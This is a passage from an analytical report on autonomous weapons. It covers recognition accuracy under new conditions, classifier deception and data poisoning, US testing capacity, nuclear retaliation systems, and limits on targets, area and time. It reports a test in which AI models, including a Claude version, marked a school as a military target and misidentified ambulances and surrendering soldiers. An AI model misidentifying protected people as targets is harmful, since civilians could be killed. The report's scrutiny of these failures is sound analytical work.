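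*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduces a newer and harder set of images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and tests ten recognition methods on it. When the training and test images came from similar conditions, the best method identified 96.4% of the vehicles correctly. The best score fell to 33.6% when the methods were trained on open ground and tested among buildings and trees, and to 43.1% when they were trained on images from a shallow viewing angle and tested at steeper ones.

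To find out why, Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything except the vehicle blacked out. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| What the network saw | Scenes like those in training | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

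In familiar scenes, a network could identify three-quarters of the vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. In new scenes the background was misleading, and the network did better with it hidden. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and scored only 16.8% in the new scenes.

The viewing angle also affected accuracy. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angles they were taken from. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

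Shaya also found that, at a 45-degree gap, networks named 22.4% of vehicles correctly when they had no training images of any vehicle at the test angle. When they had such images for most vehicles but not for a few, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the networks mostly mistook them for vehicles that did have such images. An army is likely to have plenty of pictures of its own equipment and few of an enemy's latest model or a local farmer's truck. If the same effect holds, adding pictures to the library could make errors about the missing vehicles more common.

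These figures are not estimates of a weapon's error rate, because choosing among 40 civilian models is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and a real system would combine radar with other sensors. But the experiments do show that a system that scores 97% in familiar scenes can have almost any score elsewhere. Testers should hold back whole places and viewing angles from training, rather than a random sample of images, and publish the system's score on them.

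Camouflage causes a similar loss on photographs of military vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 vehicle types, none of them camouflaged. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding the vehicle with naming it, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, even though most of the camouflaged ones were close to the camera and plainly visible. Its main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart once branches or nets had broken up their outlines.

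The team then used an AI image editor to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and performance on ordinary vehicles did not fall. But the same pictures lowered the score on multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, from 75.4 to 70.9. The editor could not reproduce the appearance of this covering. After the researchers adapted the editor with 14 pairs of pictures and used more of its output, the score reached 79.8. Developers can therefore repair much of a weakness once they know about it and have even a few real examples.

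Such examples may not exist when a commander needs them. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), a paper on detecting drones with microphones, notes that background conditions change with the seasons and that new drones make new sounds. It describes collecting recordings for every scenario as impractical and recommends that developers plan for adaptation from the start. But every adaptation changes the machine, so testers have to repeat some of the trials.

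#### The school at Minab

General-purpose AI models can interpret images without special training, which might help with the shortage of data, but in tests they have misidentified protected people and places. The evaluation company Vals asked several models to mark military targets on satellite pictures of a primary school in Minab, Iran. A US strike had hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the pictures showed that a wall had separated the school from the military compound next door for years. Claude Opus 5.5, which did worst, marked the school in 69% of trials. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that models also misidentified ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

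Vals did not test weapons in service, and asking a model to mark targets, sometimes exactly three, encourages it to find some. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

The real strike shows that people make this mistake too. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that analysts had missed both changes in the satellite pictures and public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make that error. Bloomberg later reported that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The Vals results also cast doubt on the sources' view of AI, although a system that compared old pictures with new ones or searched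 local business listings might have done better than a model looking at a single image.

A fair test of a machine would give the people it is meant to replace the same pictures and the same amount of time. If they also mark the school as a target, the machine's poor score is a reason to get better information or not to strike, rather than to leave the decision with them.

### An enemy who changes the data

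The 3/n calculation is valid only if future cases arise in the same way as the test cases, and an enemy has good reason to make sure they don't. Suppose one pattern in 10,000 defeats a classifier. A test of 1,000 random trials would probably miss it, and the classifier would look excellent. If an enemy finds the pattern and paints it on every vehicle, the classifier will fail nearly every time.

Patterns that fool a machine can be easy to find. The ICRC describes research in which a few small stickers made an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. It adds that car makers can assume most people on a city street are not trying to fool the car, but armed forces have to assume the enemy is always trying to fool their systems. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to go further and corrupt the data a system learns from. A sabotaged machine could then score well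 on a test drawn from the same data.

A rule for recognising a threat is harder to evade if it relies on something the threat must do rather than on what it looks like. The ICRC describes existing air-defence systems that fire when an object is moving within a certain range of speeds and on a certain path. A missile has to fly fast towards a ship to hit it, so an enemy cannot remove that clue without spoiling the attack. A tank's appearance is a weaker clue because a net can hide it while the tank still works. Rules based on behaviour do not protect against decoys, since anything that flies like a missile will also meet the conditions.

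Test scores therefore go out of date faster in war than in most civilian work. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, can deliberately look for failures, and each one is more informative than thousands of easy successes. But if the red team finds none, the commander has no equivalent of the 3/n formula for estimating how safe the system is, because nobody can say how the red team's ideas compare with the enemy's.

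### Testing capacity in the United States

All this requires skilled testers, and the Pentagon has recently reduced the office that checks their work. The armed services run most operational trials, which test systems under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these trials and reports on whether they were adequate. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its civilian staff. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and promised greater efficiency, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

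Accounts of the office's original size differ. Military Times gives 126 authorised civilian positions and CBS News gives 118. The rows of a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, add up to 89. All three sources put the number after the cut at 30. The table shows it rising to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 positions to four and then to five.

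The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but concludes that it reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

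Testers also lack equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for the 2025 fiscal year reports that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated computer models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. The office also asks for more full-size copies of enemy vehicles with the right radar reflections, coatings, camouflage and decoys, the features that caused errors in the academic recognition experiments. It says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis.

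GAO did not find that any autonomous weapon had gone into service untested. The cuts matter because commanders need more evidence than before, while fewer people are available to check it. Under Hegseth's counter-drone order, one safety review can support many later decisions, so an error in the original evidence has more serious consequences.

### Automatic nuclear retaliation

The rule for automatic nuclear retaliation could be as simple as "if the country is under nuclear attack, launch." It is also the hardest rule to test, because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack and nobody can stage a realistic one.

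#### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where Soviet officers monitored a new network of early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles and had not fully trusted the new system. Ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

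Petrov's job was to report to commanders, who could have waited for other evidence, although popular accounts sometimes wrongly suggest that he could launch missiles himself. Thirty years later he told the BBC that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

Petrov used information that the satellites did not provide. He had an idea of what an attack would look like, and he knew the equipment was new. A programmer could have written the rule "ignore an attack of only five missiles", but an enemy who learned of it could have begun with five. The designers would also have had to foresee the particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite to test for it.

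The base-rate calculation shows why such alarms are a poor trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that a warning system would detect 99% of attacks but raise one convincing false alarm every ten years. Over 10,000 years, it would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis that raised the yearly chance of attack to one in ten, about half of the alarms would be real, which is still far too few if a mistaken launch would start the war that the weapons exist to prevent.

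At the lower level of danger, most alarms would be correct only if false alarms occurred less than about once in 1,000 years. By the 3/n formula, showing that false alarms are this rare would take about 3,000 years of operation without one.

#### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee retaliation, called Perimeter and known in the West as the Dead Hand. Most public knowledge of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on it, and from American researchers and journalists who spoke with him and other veterans. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the Soviet military tested Perimeter in November 1984 and put it into service early in 1985.

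According to these accounts, Soviet leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. The system would then check whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether communication with the high command had failed. If both had happened, authority to act would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Hoffman writes that the Soviet Union considered a version without people but decided against it.

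On this evidence, Perimeter relied on a decision authorised in advance, but it could not start a nuclear war alone because a person still had to make a check near the end. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said it still existed and was on duty. Public sources do not establish how it works today or whether its final step still needs a crew.

#### The argument from deterrence

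Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it makes a surprise attack pointless, because killing a country's leaders before they could order a response would no longer prevent one. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier weapons could leave an American president too little time to decide. They proposed an automated system that would carry out responses chosen beforehand.

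Yarynich defended Perimeter on the grounds that it gave leaders time to see whether a warning was false. Leaders who fear that an attack will destroy their ability to retaliate are under pressure to launch as soon as they receive a warning, but they can wait if they know that retaliation will follow in any case. In 1983, that guarantee would have made it easier to ignore the five missiles that the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported.

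Yarynich's argument is good, but it supports a system that waits for nuclear explosions, not one that responds to warnings. A satellite error is much more likely than several explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership occurring together by accident. The argument also does not require the last step to be automatic. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation is likely, and a protected crew with authority to act, or submarines that an attacker cannot find, can create that belief. Removing the crew makes retaliation seem slightly more certain to an enemy, but it also means the machine could act on a mistake with nobody there to notice.

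The firing threshold leads to the same conclusion. F, the harm from a mistaken launch, is a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. M is harder to estimate, because retaliation cannot save the people the first strike has killed. Retaliation is valuable mostly as a threat that prevents the strike. The threat works only if the enemy knows about the system beforehand, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

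#### Commitments by governments

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge is broader because "informing" can cover the warning and analysis that reach a leader, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision.

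The difference matters because a leader may formally make the decision and still follow a machine. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that people tend to defer to computer-generated advice, and more so when the software appears to reason like a person. A president with a few minutes to respond to a confident warning would be exercising human control in the sense of the 2024 statement, but would have little chance to do what Petrov did.

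Both commitments are political statements, not treaties, and neither provides for inspection. Russia, the only country known to have built a system like Perimeter, did not join either.

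## Limiting the targets, area and time

Test results apply only to conditions like those of the test, and a rule covers only the situations its author thought of. Authorised limits on targets, area and time help keep the weapon within those conditions and situations. A commander who lets a gun fire for ten minutes at fast objects flying towards one ship can foresee nearly everything it might meet, but nobody can do that for a weapon that will search a whole province for a week.

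In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain that the difficulty with autonomous weapons is that something in the surroundings triggers the shot, so the person who switched the weapon on does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. They propose three kinds of control. The first restricts the weapon's targets, area, running time and effects, and shuts it down when necessary. The second keeps civilians and friendly forces out of the weapon's environment. The third, human-machine interaction, lets a person watch the weapon and step in. They argue that forces will need to combine all three, in proportions that depend on the weapon, the place and the user.

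### What a commander can restrict

The type of target often matters most. Civilians do not use tanks or anti-ship missiles, so a weapon that attacks only those is easier to authorise than one that attacks trucks. People are the hardest targets to define. A soldier who surrenders gains legal protection at that moment but may look much the same to a sensor as before.

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day. It recognises people mainly by heat and movement, so it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to fire without an operator, but prospective buyers asked for safeguards. The company said all its customers had since set the gun to fire only on a human command.

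The same weapon may need a shorter list of targets in a busier place. At sea, the Phalanx can fire at small fast boats as well as missiles, but its land version, the Centurion C-RAM, engages only incoming projectiles. According to SIPRI, the difference seems to come mainly from the greater risk of hitting bystanders on land.

A smaller area contains fewer things that the weapon could mistake for a target, and people can check it more thoroughly beforehand. Militaries can enforce the boundary by fixing the weapon in place, programming coordinates into it, or steering it remotely. A time limit matters because the area starts to change as soon as people have checked it.

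A cap on the number of engagements limits how often a machine can repeat a mistake. If a gun's computer mistakes one fishing boat for an attack craft, it will probably mistake the next one too. Making the gun wait for an officer's approval after engaging one boat would limit the damage to that boat. But if two real attack craft arrive together, the second may get through. A cap therefore makes most sense where harmless boats are common and mass attacks are unlikely.

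Forces can also adapt the area to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues list exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and barriers, signs and spoken warnings on land. SIPRI reports that air-defence crews generally update their systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and use these paths to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. These measures are much harder to apply in a town. An exclusion zone also works only if people know about it, and a ship with a broken radio may miss the warning and enter.

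Each limit needs a mechanism that acts when the weapon reaches it. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the weapon could stop, destroy itself or return to a set place. Whichever is chosen becomes another default action and can go wrong in the same way as the default for unidentified tracks. A ship's gun can return control to the crew when its permission runs out, but the ship may be lost if that happens halfway through a raid. A warning a few minutes earlier would let the captain renew the permission. A munition in flight has no crew aboard to take over and must come down somewhere.

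Supervision can make up for looser limits, but an enemy may be able to prevent it by jamming the link between the weapon and its operator. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that planners who expect jamming must rely more on restrictions built into the weapon. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That is true of a missing data link or a poor sensor, but less true of limits on area, time and target speed, which a crew can often change from day to day.

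### How an authorisation ages

Suppose a navy checks that the airspace around a ship is empty and then lets the ship's gun fire automatically. An unexpected civilian aircraft enters that airspace once in 20 hours on average. If aircraft arrive independently and are equally likely to come at any time, the chance that at least one enters within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/20)

| Time since the check | Chance that a civilian aircraft has entered |
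|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 4.9% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 3 days | 97% |

To keep the chance below 1%, the navy would have to check the airspace again after about 12 minutes.

Area has the same effect as time if traffic is spread evenly. Five minutes over an area 120 times as large also carries a 39% chance. Doubling both the area and the time quadruples the average number of aircraft a weapon will meet.

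The gun will not necessarily fire at an aircraft that enters the area. Suppose its computer would wrongly attack one in every 1,000 that enter. The chance of a false engagement is about 0.05% over ten hours, which a commander might well accept in wartime. Over ten years it rises to about 99% because the gun encounters many more aircraft, so a low error rate keeps the risk low only if encounters are few.

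Real traffic is less steady than the formula assumes. Airlines keep timetables, fishing boats leave harbour together, and families flee down the same road when shelling starts. A commander who knows these patterns can choose a quiet hour, when the risk to civilians is lower than the formula predicts. Otherwise the risk may be higher than predicted, because the fighting itself can drive civilians into the area.

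Renewing a permission helps only if someone checks the airspace again first. A navy could cover ten hours with 120 five-minute permissions, checking before each one. The chance that an aircraft turns up at some point would still be 39%, but the navy would find it at the next check, within five minutes. If an officer renews the permission 120 times without checking, the effect is the same as giving one ten-hour permission.

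The formula also leaves out changes in what the authorisers want, for example after a ceasefire. Radar cannot detect these changes, so whoever renews the permission should check the current orders as well as the airspace.

### Defending a ship

The gun that serves as a ship's last defence has a narrow task, and there is good reason to make it automatic. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) explains that engineers built such weapons to respond faster than people can. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers ten nautical miles in about a minute.

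NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes what the Phalanx does in that minute.

| Distance of the target | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | The search radar detects the object, and the computer starts to track it and gives it a priority |
| 5 miles | The computer confirms the threat, and a second radar locks on |
| About 2 miles | The gun opens fire |

The computer applies three tests before it treats an object as a threat:

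1. The object must be getting closer to the ship.
2. It must be able to manoeuvre to hit the ship, given its heading and speed.
3. Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust.

SIPRI's narrower version of the second test requires the object's predicted path to lead to the ship. The difference matters to a pilot who is going to fly past, because the aircraft could still turn and hit the ship.

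Once the gun is firing, its radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. The computer counts the target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if it changes speed and direction abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then moves on to the next threat or stops. The system can handle up to six threats at a time, but current versions carry 1,550 rounds and fire up to 4,500 a minute, so firing at the maximum rate empties the magazine in about 20 seconds.

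None of the three tests identifies the object. The Phalanx does not read the signal that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could pass all three. The speed limits exclude some harmless traffic, but a crew that lowers the minimum to catch slow drones also brings helicopters and light aircraft within the rule.

Much therefore depends on when the crew enables the automatic mode. Someone has to turn the gun on, load it and set it to "auto". SIPRI reports that a commander decides when to activate an air-defence system and can stop it at any time. SIPRI assumes that guns of this kind normally run under supervision instead of waiting for approval, though it found little public information on the rules navies follow.

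#### Rules for Aegis

Aegis coordinates the defences of a whole warship. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file says the system can track more than 100 objects at once. The ship's defences include missiles that reach much farther than the gun, so a mistake by Aegis could hit something many miles away that posed no danger to the ship.

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews set up Aegis before a deployment. Officers write if-then rules, called doctrine statements, based on features such as a track's speed, height and distance, and the captain approves them. The crew also chooses how much Aegis may do under each rule. The settings range from an operator carrying out the steps by hand to Auto-Special, in which Aegis fires by itself at whatever meets the conditions. The rules can also set which weapon to use and how many shots to fire at each target.

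According to SIPRI, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, adds in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that Aegis and the Patriot can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Human control can also fail. The crew, not an automatic mode, made the decision to fire when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

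#### The gun's record

In the 1970s the Navy fired several kinds of missile at an old destroyer fitted with a prototype Phalanx gun. The gun shot all of them down, according to NavWeaps, but its record at sea is more mixed.

In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. A commander who worries only about false engagements will overlook this danger of withholding permission to fire.

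Two accidents show the danger of having friendly ships within range. In October 1989, during an exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and kept firing at it as it fell. Some rounds hit USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud. Four rounds hit the Missouri, about 3 miles away, without injuring anyone. A British destroyer shot down the missile.

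A limit on where the gun could point might have prevented both accidents. NavWeaps notes that software and mechanical stops already keep the Phalanx from shooting its own ship. Protecting a neighbouring ship is harder because the safe directions change as both ships move.

In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both crew members ejected safely. The radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, and a gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. Because the gun was under manual control, the accident is evidence of poor recognition and human error, not of a failure in the automatic mode.

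In January 2024, USS Gravely successfully used its Phalanx gun against a missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed that the ship used the Phalanx but would not explain why it had not used a longer-range weapon. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, credited the ship in its announcement but did not name the gun. It is not publicly established whether the gun was in automatic mode.

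TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, citing CNN, describes this interception as the first time in the campaign that a US ship had needed its Phalanx. Ships had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Osborn similarly judges in *Ocean Warrior Defenses* that few threats in the region have got through the outer defences in recent years. A ship's total interceptions are therefore little evidence of how well the gun performs. Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that USS Spruance downed 16 drones and missiles on its latest deployment, but other weapons may have shot down most or all of them.

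The land version has a larger claimed total. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes it, told Navy Times that it had defeated 105 attacks, a figure from around 2008. The manufacturer's count can't be converted into a success rate without the number of attacks that got through.

### Rockets and anti-tank missiles

Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptor missiles at incoming rockets. It predicts where each rocket will land, and one of its main rules is to ignore rockets heading for open ground, which saves interceptors for those that threaten towns. SIPRI describes this as a choice about whether a rocket is worth stopping. Operators can approve each launch or supervise while the system fires, depending on how urgent the threat is.

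Holding fire is an unusually safe default for Iron Dome because a rocket that lands in an empty field harms nobody. But the people who draw the map have to know which fields are empty, because even a perfect prediction of the landing point would not correct a mistake in the map. In July 2014 a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin community in the Negev desert. Civil-rights campaigners complained that Iron Dome treated villages the state did not recognise as open ground.

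Israeli officials usually say that Iron Dome stops about 90% of the rockets it tries to intercept. Suppose an enemy fires 1,000 rockets, 700 of them toward open ground, and Iron Dome stops 270 of the other 300. Its success rate is 90%, although it stopped only 27% of all the rockets fired. Counting only attempted interceptions is fair for a system that is supposed to ignore harmless rockets, but outsiders cannot check the official figure without the launch data. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, disputed the figure after studying videos of the fighting in November 2012. He argued that most interceptors approached their targets from angles at which they were unlikely to destroy the warhead.

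Protection systems for armoured vehicles work much faster. A sensor detects an incoming rocket or missile, a computer checks its speed and path, and a launcher fires at it just before it hits. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one launched from within 10 metres. The crew can switch the system off if something goes wrong, but they cannot approve or veto a particular shot.

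Armies can accept this because the other limits are tight. The system fires only at a fast object that is about to hit the vehicle, it acts within a small area, and the engagement is over almost at once. Many of these systems use explosives, though, which endanger people nearby. A crew can switch the system off when their own infantry are close, but an enemy with a rocket launcher may be close at the same time. SIPRI reported in 2017 that concern for civilians and friendly troops was one reason the United States had not yet adopted such a system. The US Army has since fitted Trophy, an Israeli model, to some of its tanks.

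Israel's forces reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when they used Trophy on their Merkava tanks, than in Lebanon in 2006. SIPRI also cites a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in 2014. These results are encouraging, but the two wars differed in terrain, enemy and tactics. Comparing losses also does not show how many rounds Trophy tried and failed to stop.

### Loosening the limits

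In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the comparison that advocates of autonomous weapons sometimes make with navies, which have used them safely for decades. He imagines a crew that sets an Aegis ship to fire automatically, turns it towards enemy territory and then gets off. The software would be the same as with the crew aboard, but the risk would be vastly greater.

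#### Mines with no time limit

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, observes that most automatic targeting began at sea and in the air, where the surroundings are generally simpler. Landmines were the exception, and they can be very crude machines; Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine's switch to the one in a toaster. A mine stays in one place and explodes once, so its area and number of attacks are tightly limited. But a pressure-operated mine will attack anyone heavy enough to set it off, with no time limit.

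A soldier may lay a mine to stop an attack expected that week, but a farmer who steps on it twenty years later also meets the condition for setting it off. *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by campaigners against mines, counted 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was recorded. The total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so it overstates the harm from mines alone.

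Designers can limit how long a mine stays active by making it destroy or deactivate itself. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, requires this for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet this standard, 1,000 will remain after 30 days and ten will still work after 120 days. That is a large improvement, but people crossing the field cannot tell which mines still work.

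Permission to attack that lasts a long time is easier to defend when the targets and area are tightly limited. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine that sat on the deep sea floor and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed away. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low because there were no civilian objects in the deep sea. This seems right for the wartime use he describes, although a neutral country's submarine would not have known where the minefields were, and a mine left active after the war would have kept attacking.

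#### Weapons that search a wide area

The American CBU-105 bomb is an example of a weapon that acts within a limited area. It releases 40 small devices, each able to find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. A crew drops the bomb on a group of vehicles they have already chosen, and it covers at most about 1,500 by 500 feet. US forces used it in Iraq in 2003.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small flying weapon meant to find missile launchers that fired and then hid. It would fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles, about 2,300 times the area the bomb covers, for anything that matched its library of targets. Testers found that it worked, but the Pentagon never put it into service. Work explains that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. SIPRI also mentions cost, technical problems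 and controversy over letting weapons choose their targets.

Pentagon policy, as Work describes it, calls for such a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request an operator's input before continuing. A data link would have let LOCAAS request that input, but it would also have made the weapon more expensive and created a signal the enemy could attack.

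Israel kept developing these weapons, known as *loitering munitions* because they can circle while they look for a target. SIPRI identified four models in service in 2017 that could find and attack targets without help, all of them Israeli. One, the Harpy NG, can search for nine hours. If an unexpected aircraft arrived every 20 hours on average, the chance of at least one arriving in that time would be 36%.

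An anti-radar weapon, however, searches for radars rather than aircraft, and this narrow target type makes up for some of the extra time. SIPRI found that armed forces seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air-defence radars, which can be detected by their signals. For targets such as armoured vehicles, they seemed to prefer a mode in which an operator watches and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop, a related weapon, in this supervised mode in 2016. It hit six Armenian targets, including a bus carrying volunteers. A general instruction to attack buses would have been indefensible, so someone had to judge whether to attack that particular bus.

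#### Drones that lose their link

The war in Ukraine has given designers a strong reason to let drones act alone. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones need a constant link to an operator. If jamming, hills or distance break the link, the drone usually drifts off course or crashes.

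A modest remedy is to let the drone finish an attack that its operator has begun. The operator marks a vehicle on the video, and software tracks it and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the situation has little time to change. As with a homing torpedo, a person has chosen the target. But once the link has failed, the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle.

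The designers must also decide what happens if the software loses sight of the vehicle. If the drone crashes or flies home, the permission still applies to one target. If it looks for another vehicle of the same kind, it has become a small loitering munition, and its search has no boundary unless someone has programmed one. By contrast, published details suggest that Trophy, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, shuts down if the link to the operator fails.

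#### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. Neither function lets a drone choose whom to attack. A typical strike mission still involves several people, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

In 2023 a representative of Saker, a Ukrainian company, told New Scientist that its Scout drones had, on a small scale, attacked Russian targets without human control. No public evidence shows how often this happened or whether the drones chose the right targets. In 2025 another company, Auterion, announced a contract to supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. The contract is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how accurate the kits are or how much autonomy Ukrainian commanders allow them.

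The strongest candidate on the Russian side is the V2U, the drone that can reportedly choose its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence has published details of its components, including an onboard computer that can analyse images. Wreckage can show that a drone has the hardware to recognise a target, but not easily whether a person had picked the target before the link was lost. Ukraine also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless.

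CSIS is inconsistent about how far Russia has gone towards full autonomy. Its paper concludes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later, while urging the United States to experiment sooner, it describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The more cautious statement fits the public evidence better. Flight records of attacks on targets that no operator had marked would be much stronger evidence of full autonomy, especially if they came with the orders that set the drone's search area, time limit and list of targets.

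## Checking that the law lets the decision be made early

An attack can be tightly limited in area and time and still be unlawful. Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, the people who plan and launch attacks have duties, and they keep those duties when a machine picks the moment to fire. Anyone who authorises a weapon in advance therefore has to judge at that point whether its attacks will be lawful.

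Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States is not a party to it, but Schmitt and Thurnher note in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most of its rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. Three duties matter most when a decision is made in advance.

| Duty | What attackers must do | What they can settle beforehand | What depends on the time of the attack |
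|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Which types of object are military | Whether this object is one of them, and still is |
| Proportionality | Refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage | The size of the blast, and how much civilian harm a type of target could ever justify | Who is nearby, and what destroying the target would achieve |
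| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target, reduce civilian harm and call off an unlawful attack | The choice of weapon, place and hour | New information that ought to stop the attack |

### When an attack begins

An autonomous weapon may fire hours after someone switches it on, so lawyers have to decide when the legal duties apply. The ICRC (2026) argues that each engagement is a separate attack and that all of them begin at activation. It reasons that people have to make the legal assessment, and no person takes part after activation. It acknowledges that other lawyers define an attack differently.

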